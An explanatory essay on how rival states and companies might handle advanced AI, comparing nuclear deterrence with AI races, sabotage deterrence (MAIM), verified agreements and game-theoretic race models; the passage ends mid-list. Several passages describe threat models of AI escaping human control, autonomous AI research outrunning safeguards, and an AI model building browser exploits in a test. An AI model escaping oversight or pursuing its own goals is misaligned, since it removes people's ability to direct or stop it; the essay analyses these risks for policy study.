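# Deterrence or cooperation: how rival states and companies should develop advanced AI

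## The two assumptions and the nuclear ideas behind them

States and companies are competing to build advanced artificial intelligence, and each has to assume something about its rivals. Most writing on the subject starts from one of two assumptions. The first, which comes from nuclear strategy, is that a rival will seek dominance if it can, and that only the prospect of damage or failure will deter it. The second is that rivals, however much they distrust each other, share enough interests to agree to limit or share the technology. Their main shared interest is avoiding a catastrophe that would harm them all.

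Suppose a government's intelligence service reports that a rival may be months away from an AI system far stronger than any other. The report could be wrong. The government can speed up its own programme to try to get there first, threaten the rival's project, propose talks and offer limits on its own work in return, or hold back and hope the rival does the same. Holding back may leave it at the mercy of a rival bent on dominance, but racing would start the race it feared if the rival would otherwise have stopped.

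The government fears superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival. It might also lose control of the system, meaning that humans could no longer direct or stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: armies and companies come to depend on automation they can't switch off, somebody deliberately releases a dangerous system, or automated AI research outruns its safeguards. Nuclear weapons pose no closely similar danger, because a warhead doesn't start pursuing its own goals. Loss of control is also the main reason for the cooperative assumption, because a system that nobody controls threatens its maker along with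 everyone else.

Nobody has built a superintelligence as of late 2026. But the strongest AI systems now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, they have proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them. People still direct that research. If they stopped, the result would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion: fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. That step no longer looks remote, which is why governments now discuss the problem. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a plain synonym for AI. That is a different and far broader sense of the word.)

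### How mutually assured destruction works

Mutually assured destruction, or MAD, is a nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The strategist Donald Brennan coined the name in 1962 and meant the acronym as a criticism.

The standoff depends less on how many weapons each side has than on how many would survive an attack. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967), then US Secretary of Defense, set the standard that the United States must be able to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. A first-strike capability, by contrast, is the ability to destroy the forces the victim would retaliate with, not just to shoot first.

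McNamara's figures show how large a margin he thought the standard needed. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers below ground, 656 more missile launchers on 41 submarines, most of them hidden at sea at any time, and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. By his estimate, 400 of those could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, so the United States could lose four fifths of its alert weapons and still carry out the threat. Soviet leaders also had to believe that the United States could and would do so, which is why McNamara insisted that the capability be credible as well as actual.

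The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation of why such an arrangement would be stable. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he pointed out that both sides can have a second-strike capability at the same time, so one side can be safe without making the other less safe. Protecting retaliatory forces costs much less than trying to destroy them, so neither side has to match every weapon the other buys. And in a crisis, neither side gains by striking first. None of this holds if the weapons are easy to destroy before launch, because each side then has to use them early or lose them. Jervis thought the vulnerable bombers and missiles of the 1950s had put both powers in roughly that position, and that the decade would have been even more dangerous if their leaders had understood it.

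### Why a missile shield can look like a threat

Under MAD, each side's population is a hostage for its good behaviour. A state that shields its own people is therefore free to attack, which is why a rival might object to a shield even though it kills nobody. As Jervis put it, in the context of deterrence, "offensive weapons are those that provide defense."

For example, suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and needs 400 to arrive, McNamara's figure, for its threat to deter. If its rival destroys half of them in a surprise attack, the state still has 500, which is enough. Now suppose the rival builds a shield that can stop 200 warheads. If the state attacks first with everything, 800 still get through, so the shield has saved very little. If the rival attacks first, only 300 of the surviving 500 arrive, which is too few to deter. The shield is therefore much more useful to the rival if it attacks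 first than if it is attacked first.

The obvious remedy is for the state to build more warheads. If it had 1,200, 600 would survive a first strike and 400 of those could get through the shield. But if the state launched all 1,200 in an attack of its own, 1,000 would get through, as many as before the shield was built.

McNamara reached the same conclusion about the real case. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he argued that an American anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system would force the Soviet Union to enlarge its offensive forces, so an attack would be no less likely and would do about as much damage. He made this argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in June 1967. A photograph caption published by the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Five years later, the two governments still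 signed the ABM Treaty, which limited such defences.

The United States later withdrew from the treaty, and the argument revived after President Trump ordered the Golden Dome missile shield in January 2025. China and Russia objected that May, using the same reasoning as the arithmetic above. Liang (2025), in *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*, reported that they described an American strike on their nuclear forces, after which the shield would only have to deal with a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, think the shield won't work against long-range missiles but will provoke a build-up anyway, because rivals plan against what a defence might become. They cite the new delivery systems that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 in direct response to the American withdrawal from the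 treaty.

Not everyone finds this so alarming. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* argues that whether a weapon is offensive depends mainly on how a state uses it, and that it is hard to imagine China or Russia responding to Golden Dome with a massive first strike. It also accepts that both countries may develop weapons to counter the shield. The disagreement is more about how close this brings anyone to war than about whether rivals respond.

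### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means convincing a rival that an action would fail or bring it too much harm, so that it chooses not to act. The two main methods are punishment and denial. As an article in War on the Rocks explains the usual distinction, punishment inflicts more pain than the attack is worth, while denial makes the target too difficult to take and hold. Suppose an aggressor expects to succeed with probability *p*, gains *G* if it does, and suffers harm *C* for trying. It attacks when *pG* is greater than *C*. Punishment raises *C*, and denial lowers *p* or *G*.

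MAD is a nearly pure case of deterrence by punishment, since a second strike saves none of the launching country's cities. Most cases mix punishment with denial, and *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs*, a journal article on denial, acknowledges that the two overlap. For example, an air defence that shoots down half the bombers both weakens the raid and inflicts losses on the attacker.

Timing matters a great deal for AI because a victim can retaliate afterwards only if it still has the means, and it may not have them once a rival has gained a decisive strategic advantage. Deterring a bid for that kind of lead therefore requires a threat to stop it before it succeeds. This is mostly deterrence by denial, although destroying the rival's computers also punishes it. The nuclear analogy is looser on this point than the shared vocabulary suggests.

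### The security dilemma and assurance

Rivals can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to conquer anything. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its own safety make the other less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis traced this to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their promises. One of his examples is a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis noticed that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

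In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether a rival can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Telling them apart is hard with AI, because much of the same computing hardware can serve a hospital, a weapons laboratory or an attempt to build superintelligence.

The way out of a security dilemma is assurance, which means giving a rival good reason to believe it won't be exploited if it holds back. Words alone are rarely enough. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so each gave up some of its ability to attack the other. Jervis suggested that in the Cold War the United States might similarly give up part of its ability to hunt submarines, so that the Soviet Union could be sure its own missile submarines were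 safe. He also recognized that no government can bind its successors, and that a rival that is content today may not be content in ten years.

It is also uncertain whether rivals respond to restraint. McNamara believed in 1967 that each side's build-up drove the other's. Five years earlier, he had advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", as the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). Krepon also quotes a later defence secretary, Harold Brown, who supported arms control but complained that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up." If Brown was right, the Soviets had reasons to build that American restraint could not change. Whether the same is true of a rival's AI programme is a question of fact about that rival, which can't be settled by game theory.

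### Three claims that travel together

People who speak of "MAD assumptions" about AI tend to conflate three claims: that rivals are hostile, that mutual vulnerability is stabilising, and that only threats enforce restraint. A person can accept one and reject another.

McNamara, who did more than anyone to make assured destruction official policy, did not need to assume that the Soviet Union was hostile. He thought it was probably not seeking a first-strike capability, and he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its retaliatory forces whatever Moscow intended. Planners often presumed the worst. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes Cold War estimates of Soviet intent as an analysis of capabilities combined with worst-case scenarios. The peace that followed does not show that the presumption was right. *Dancing in the Dark*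 (2023), by the think tank HCSS, compares the problem to Sherlock Holmes's dog that did not bark, because a rival deterred by threats behaves the same way as a rival that never meant to attack.

Supporters of a national missile shield accept the first claim but reject the second. They think the rival is dangerous, so they don't want to stay vulnerable to it. Rejecting the first claim and accepting the second is just as coherent. Someone might consider the present rival government fairly harmless but still prefer that both sides remain vulnerable, since governments change.

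The third claim fits the historical record least well. In the ABM Treaty, two hostile powers agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles. The threat of retaliation backed the treaty, but that threat alone had not stopped either power from working on defences, and they negotiated limits. Deterrence can also rely on more than threats of force. A report from Sandia National Laboratories lists entanglement and norms alongside punishment and denial. Entanglement means that an attacker would damage its own interests, such as trade, and norms deter through the consequences of breaking an accepted rule.

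Still, agreements last only as long as the parties want them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds that nuclear-armed states are investing in deterrence rather than cooperation. This is a reason to doubt treaties that rest on goodwill, but a weaker argument against treaties with inspections, which governments need mainly when they don't trust their rivals.

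### Four positions on AI

Proposals for handling the AI rivalry fall roughly into four positions, which combine these claims differently.

The first position is to seek a monopoly by reaching the strongest AI before anyone else and using the lead to set the terms. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress from its advisory commission on China. The commission wanted a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. People who hold this position assume the rival is hostile and refuse to accept mutual vulnerability.

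Hendrycks and colleagues propose to deter by sabotage instead. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which every state expects its rivals to sabotage any bid it makes for AI dominance. The idea depends more on mutual vulnerability than on hostility, since Hendrycks and colleagues trace the competition to each state's need for security, and a rival with no wish to dominate could still lose control of the AI it builds.

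A third group wants verified agreements, in which states limit what they build and check each other by technical or human means. This requires a shared interest but little trust. The last position, voluntary restraint, asks governments or companies to slow down or stop at some danger point without inspections or penalties, expecting others to do the same. It relies on the most charitable view of the rival, and Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because armies want the hazardous capabilities that would trigger a pause.

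Most authors draw on both deterrence and cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest and put cooperation first, but they also leave room for "carefully crafted deterrence measures."

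## How much a lead in AI is worth

All four positions depend on what the winner of a race would gain. A government might accept enormous risks to come first if winning meant ruling everyone else, and its rivals might risk a war to stop it. Neither would make sense if the prize were a few good months for a software industry. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires a lead large enough for "complete world domination". A lead could fall far short of that and still be worth a great deal. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race without such a prize is much less frightening, because the losers can still catch up and the winner can't dominate all of them together.

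### From automated research to domination

The case for a decisive advantage starts with automated AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which its owner then copies 10,000 times. On paper, the copies would do the work of a million researchers. The overall speedup they consider is only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. Because that is so far below a millionfold, it leaves a lot of room for copies that duplicate each other's work and experiments that have to wait for computing power.

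The next stage is the intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no people directing it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state that reached this stage could advance quickly to superintelligence while its rivals were still far behind. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

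Superhuman scientists and engineers could then design new weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming advantage in any fight short of nuclear war, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the rival's nuclear weapons no longer protect it either. Hendrycks and Khoja name as candidates advanced missile defences, better drones, and cyberweapons that could comprehensively destroy a country's systems. They consider any one of these less important than the ability to keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else.

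The rival's second-strike capability is the hardest obstacle to overcome. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could threaten the submarines and mobile launchers that are meant to survive, as well as the missiles themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that autonomous weapons might destroy command posts. Better tracking and better defences would reinforce each other. In the earlier example, 500 of a state's 1,000 warheads survived a surprise attack, and a shield stopped 200 of those. If better tracking let the attacker destroy 850 warheads, the same shield could stop all 150 that were left. Even a false belief that a rival could do this might lead a state to put its nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert.

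All four steps have to work. If each had a 70% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably reply that no state can base its security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. A one in four chance of ending up at a rival's mercy is enough to alarm a defence ministry. It is a weaker reason to start a race, because a state that races has to weigh the same one in four chance of success against everything that could go wrong on the way.

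### Why coming first might not be enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single advance would be decisive. Call today's AI level 1, the next generation level 2, and so on. People who want to race seem to imagine that AI at some level would dominate everything below it, including the level just before. But perhaps a state would need level 30 to dominate rivals stuck at level 15. Then a state one or two levels behind would be at a disadvantage but safe.

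Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give three reasons why such a gap may never open. Progress may stay gradual, as it was from 2022 to 2025. A rival may steal the leading model, since a trained model is a set of files. And a nuclear power may be able to protect its arsenal from AI-assisted attacks even if its own AI is worse. Theft seems the best supported of these reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop a determined attempt by a well-resourced state. However, a rival that stole a model would still need the skill and the computers to use it.

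A broader objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, so its value depends on what people in thousands of organisations manage to do with it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical fields trails invention by decades. In November 2026, after much faster progress than most people had expected, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years.

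States may have similar trouble turning a lead in AI into military power. Ding and Dafoe (2023), whose work Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise, looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that progress in AI would quickly bring a state military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Even a state with brilliant designs would need factories to make those weapons.

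If they are right, rivals also have more to offer each other. A cancer drug that a Chinese laboratory discovers with AI will work on American patients, and a country that is good at adopting technology can profit from inventions made elsewhere. This makes a lead less valuable, though a treaty would still be difficult. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want societies to become more resilient instead of relying on keeping the technology from dangerous people.

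The argument from slow adoption is weakest for cyberattacks, which need no factory, no clinical trial and no retrained workforce. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which a model called GLM 5.3 studied security patches that hadn't reached users yet and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 did this even though it was months behind the best models in cyber capability. A state that is losing the race can evidently still do a lot of damage, which makes it harder to dominate.

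### How far behind the followers are

Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. Most newer figures compare closed models, which companies sell access to, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of each leading open-weight model on a common index and looked up when a closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

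These numbers fluctuate. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. The lag also depends on the type of task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag in cybersecurity roughly twice the one Raschka measured overall. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models from different years, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made.

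Such figures only roughly track the gap between China and the United States. Any real advantage the American government has would lie in models the public can't use, and Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A lag in days also doesn't show how many copies of a model a country can run. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. With equally good models, the United States could therefore run about seven times as many artificial researchers as China, if someone could pool all its computers for that purpose.

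Followers also benefit from the leaders' work through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer can collect these outputs through ordinary paid access. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials reportedly defended the practice as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

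The value of a lead depends a lot on who is right, because nobody can distil a model that its maker keeps to itself. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, an American company could pull away by reserving its best systems for its own research, as it probably would in a recursion. The lag between public models would then be a poor guide to the real lag. If Chinese companies rely mainly on their own work, secrecy would help the leader much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that diminishing returns to computing power and data should also help followers keep up, because pushing the frontier forward takes more resources than catching up with it. They concede that better algorithms might not have the same diminishing returns.

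### How months could turn into dominance

Hendrycks and Khoja don't dispute that the two countries are only months apart. They reply to Wildeford and Delaney that months could be enough, because a recursion might let the leader scale up its research so dramatically that a rival a few months behind would never recover. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the same point more precisely, saying that the gap in capability is what endangers a state, and that a small gap in time becomes a large gap in capability when progress speeds up.

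Time horizons, a measure developed by the nonprofit evaluator METR, give a rough estimate of how much a lead is worth. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, at which it succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If horizons double every *D* months and a follower is *L* months behind, the leader can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag of open-weight models at 4.4 months and the doubling time of closed models at 5.5, which implies that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

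With METR's newer doubling time, a follower three months behind faces a ratio of about 1.8, which is an annoyance. If research sped up tenfold, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, and the follower stayed three months behind, the doubling time would fall to 11 days and the ratio would rise to more than 300.

The formula leaves out a lot. An AI that can do tasks 300 times as long doesn't make an army 300 times as strong. The follower also might not stay three months behind, since it could speed up its own research or steal the leader's model. Mozilla, which favours open models, found that the horizons of open-weight models were doubling every 3.9 months, faster than those of closed models. But the example shows why being "only months apart" isn't much comfort if a recursion is coming, and why Hendrycks and Khoja want to make attempting one a red line.

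Authors also disagree about how long a recursion would take. David Abecassis thinks it could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja, answering his criticism, say that most projections allow months to years before it produces superintelligence. If it took years, a rival would have time to copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work, and the lead would be far less secure.

### How much of the research AI already does

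METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR studied internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

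The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The share of research that AI does is a separate figure from the 80%, and Anthropic's own estimate of it is much lower. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. A true recursion would need AI to lead all of the work without supervision, and the last part may be the hardest to automate.

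A doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this study, explains why:

- Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
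- Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
- Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. This brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

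Both people who expect recursive self-improvement soon and people who doubt it can cite this result. If Cotra is right, researchers already work as though they had ten days for every one, yet the overall pace of progress has only doubled. By the same square rule, making algorithms improve ten times as fast would take at least a hundredfold boost to labour if computing power for experiments stayed the same. But better AI gives researchers a bigger boost, which produces better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's conclusions that it saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

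Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a computer can check the answer. AI does worse at deciding what is worth doing. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues, who see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work, had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research and write it up. Expert reviewers rejected the papers. Since a recursion would require AI to choose its own research directions, these results are probably the best current evidence that one hasn't begun, but they aren't evidence that one is far off.

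The acceleration also means that a lag of a given length represents more progress than it used to. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was 130 days behind the frontier when its weights were released in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026, so the lag of the best Chinese open-weight model had halved. But if the frontier was moving twice as fast by then, 64 days covered about as much progress as 128 days had before, and Chinese developers were still about as far behind. The comparison is rough, because Raschka and METR used different indexes and METR's estimate concerns one company. Still, it suggests that the followers have sped up along with the leaders so far, which they would have to continue doing to keep up during recursive self-improvement.

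### Where AI resembles nuclear weapons

Writers on both sides use nuclear weapons as a yardstick. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, as the scarce material that a government can try to control. Wildeford and Delaney list features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI lacks most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they use the parallel to explain their proposal, and that their argument for it rests on AI's own features. The comparison fits some features better than others:

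| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to a rival | Could destroy it as a state | Could do so if a lead proves decisive | Fairly close |
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips in large data centres | Fairly close |
| Civilian use | Power stations and medicine | Almost every industry | Partial |
| Copying | Every warhead needs its own material | A thief can copy the files | Poor |
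| Effect on further progress | A warhead doesn't design warheads | AI helps to build its successor | Poor |
| Warning | A missile launch is hard to miss | Progress is gradual and partly secret | Poor |
| Control | A warhead does nothing by itself | A system may escape human control | Poor |
| Value of coming second | A small force that survives can still deter | Nobody knows | Uncertain |

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. That four-year lead was much longer than any lead in AI today, but it did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. Later, once both countries had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, it mattered little which had more weapons.

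A lead in AI would be similar to the American monopoly on the bomb if a slightly weaker system were enough to protect its owner. But that monopoly didn't make the next bomb easier to invent, whereas an AI system can help its owner build a better one. No AI company has yet removed people from that process, so existing measurements can't show how far it would go without them.

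## Why rivals race even when racing endangers both

Two governments can agree that a race to superintelligence is dangerous, wish that nobody would race, and race anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains how this can happen. Its models leave out most of politics, but they make it easy to see which assumption an argument depends on. For example, changing one number in a model can change whether the best choice is to race or hold back.

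### A worked example

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. If both hold back, progress is slower but fairly safe, and each values that outcome at 8 (the numbers here are invented). If only A races, it probably wins but might lose control of a system built in a hurry, so A values this outcome at 6 and B at 0. If both race, the danger is greater and neither can be sure of winning, so each values the outcome at 3.

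| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| A races | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back. Restraint is worth 8*p* to A, because A gets 8 if B holds back and nothing if B races. Racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 3*p*. A therefore does at least as well by holding back only if 8*p* is at least 3 + 3*p*, which means *p* must be at least 0.6.

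If A thinks B is only 50% likely to hold back, racing has an expected value of 4.5 and restraint 4, so A races. If B reasons the same way, both get 3 when they could have had 8, even though neither wanted to exploit the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other does too.

Now suppose a lone racer gets 9, perhaps because the prize is bigger or the technology is safer. Racing is then worth 3 + 6*p*, so restraint would be the better choice only if *p* were above 1.5, which is impossible. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help because A would prefer 9 to 8 even if it were certain that B would hold back.

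A threat of sabotage can change that. Say B would attack A's project if A raced alone, and the attack would succeed half the time, leaving A with 3 when it did. A's expected payoff from racing alone falls from 9 to 6, the average of 9 and 3. If the other payoffs stay the same, this restores the original table and its 0.6 threshold. The threat removes the temptation to race when a rival holds back. But A will still race if it thinks B is less than 60% likely to hold back, so each side still needs assurance that the other will do so.

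The threat also has to be strong enough. If *T* is the lone racer's payoff, the threshold is 3/(11 − *T*) as long as *T* is below 8. If a weak threat cut that payoff from 9 to only 7.5, A would still need to be 86% confident in B. Sabotage might also help the side that held back, as well as hurt the racer. If it raised that side's payoff from 0 to 1.5, the threshold would fall from 0.6 to about 0.43.

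### How dangerous the race has to be

AI resembles a prisoner's dilemma if a rival does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint, and a stag hunt if it does worse. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times as bad a catastrophe would be as victory would be good. That threshold is 10% for a catastrophe nine times as bad and 1% for one 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who both run AI companies, have put the chance at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

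But near that boundary, an agreement needs a lot of trust. The post assumes that the sides are evenly matched and that losing is as bad as winning is good. On those assumptions, if catastrophe is nine times as bad, a state has to be 81% confident that its rival will hold back when the chance of catastrophe is 12%, and 44% confident when it is 20%. The post is right that fear of losing can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the trust needed. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of catastrophe would rise from 44% to 71%.

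Researchers at the think tank RAND reached a similar result. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk of accelerating exceeds the advantage of coming first, although the countries might still accelerate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could also create conditions for cooperation.

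In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for one rival being ahead, as is usually the case in reality. They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. A pause in their model is a slower but perfectly safe route to superintelligence, so the leader can still win after pausing. They measure the harm from a catastrophe in multiples of the value of a safe win.

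With level rivals, a winner-takes-all prize and little technical uncertainty, their formulas give these results:

- If a catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 wins, both sides race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 wins, the game is a stag hunt, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above 8.9 wins, each side pauses whatever the other does.

When one side is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both pause, the leader may pause even if its rival races, while the laggard races even though the leader has paused. This happens if a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". The laggard has little chance of winning safely, so it has less to lose by racing. A leading state may therefore need to worry more about its rival's temptation to race than about its own.

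### *Racing to the Precipice*

These models treat safety as a choice between racing and stopping. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model of an AI race, each team instead chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Each team also has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

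Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

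| Situation | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| The same, but *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| The same as the top row, but *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same as the top row, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when teams feel less enmity toward each other. It is also safer when *μ* is larger, because skill then matters more and cutting corners helps a team less. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams gamble, and the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

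Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. In the top row, teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, take every precaution, because carelessness would probably hurt them more than it helped. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead divided by *e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it takes less than a third of the possible precautions. If the two best teams are equally skilled, the winner takes none. Total ignorance is always safest in this model, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when *μ* and *e* are both low.

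This is not an argument against inspections, because every team in the model races and the information concerns how good the rivals are. An inspector who confirms that a rival has stopped provides different information, which raises *p* in the worked example. But inspectors may learn both whether a rival has stopped and how good it is. Ideally they would report that a rival was keeping its promise without revealing how quickly it could win if it broke that promise.

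### The "Suicide Region"

A model first posted in December 2025 reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two evenly matched players who are close to deploying AGI. The model uses these quantities:

- *V* is the value of the AGI to whoever deploys it first.
- *I* is the cost of the investment.
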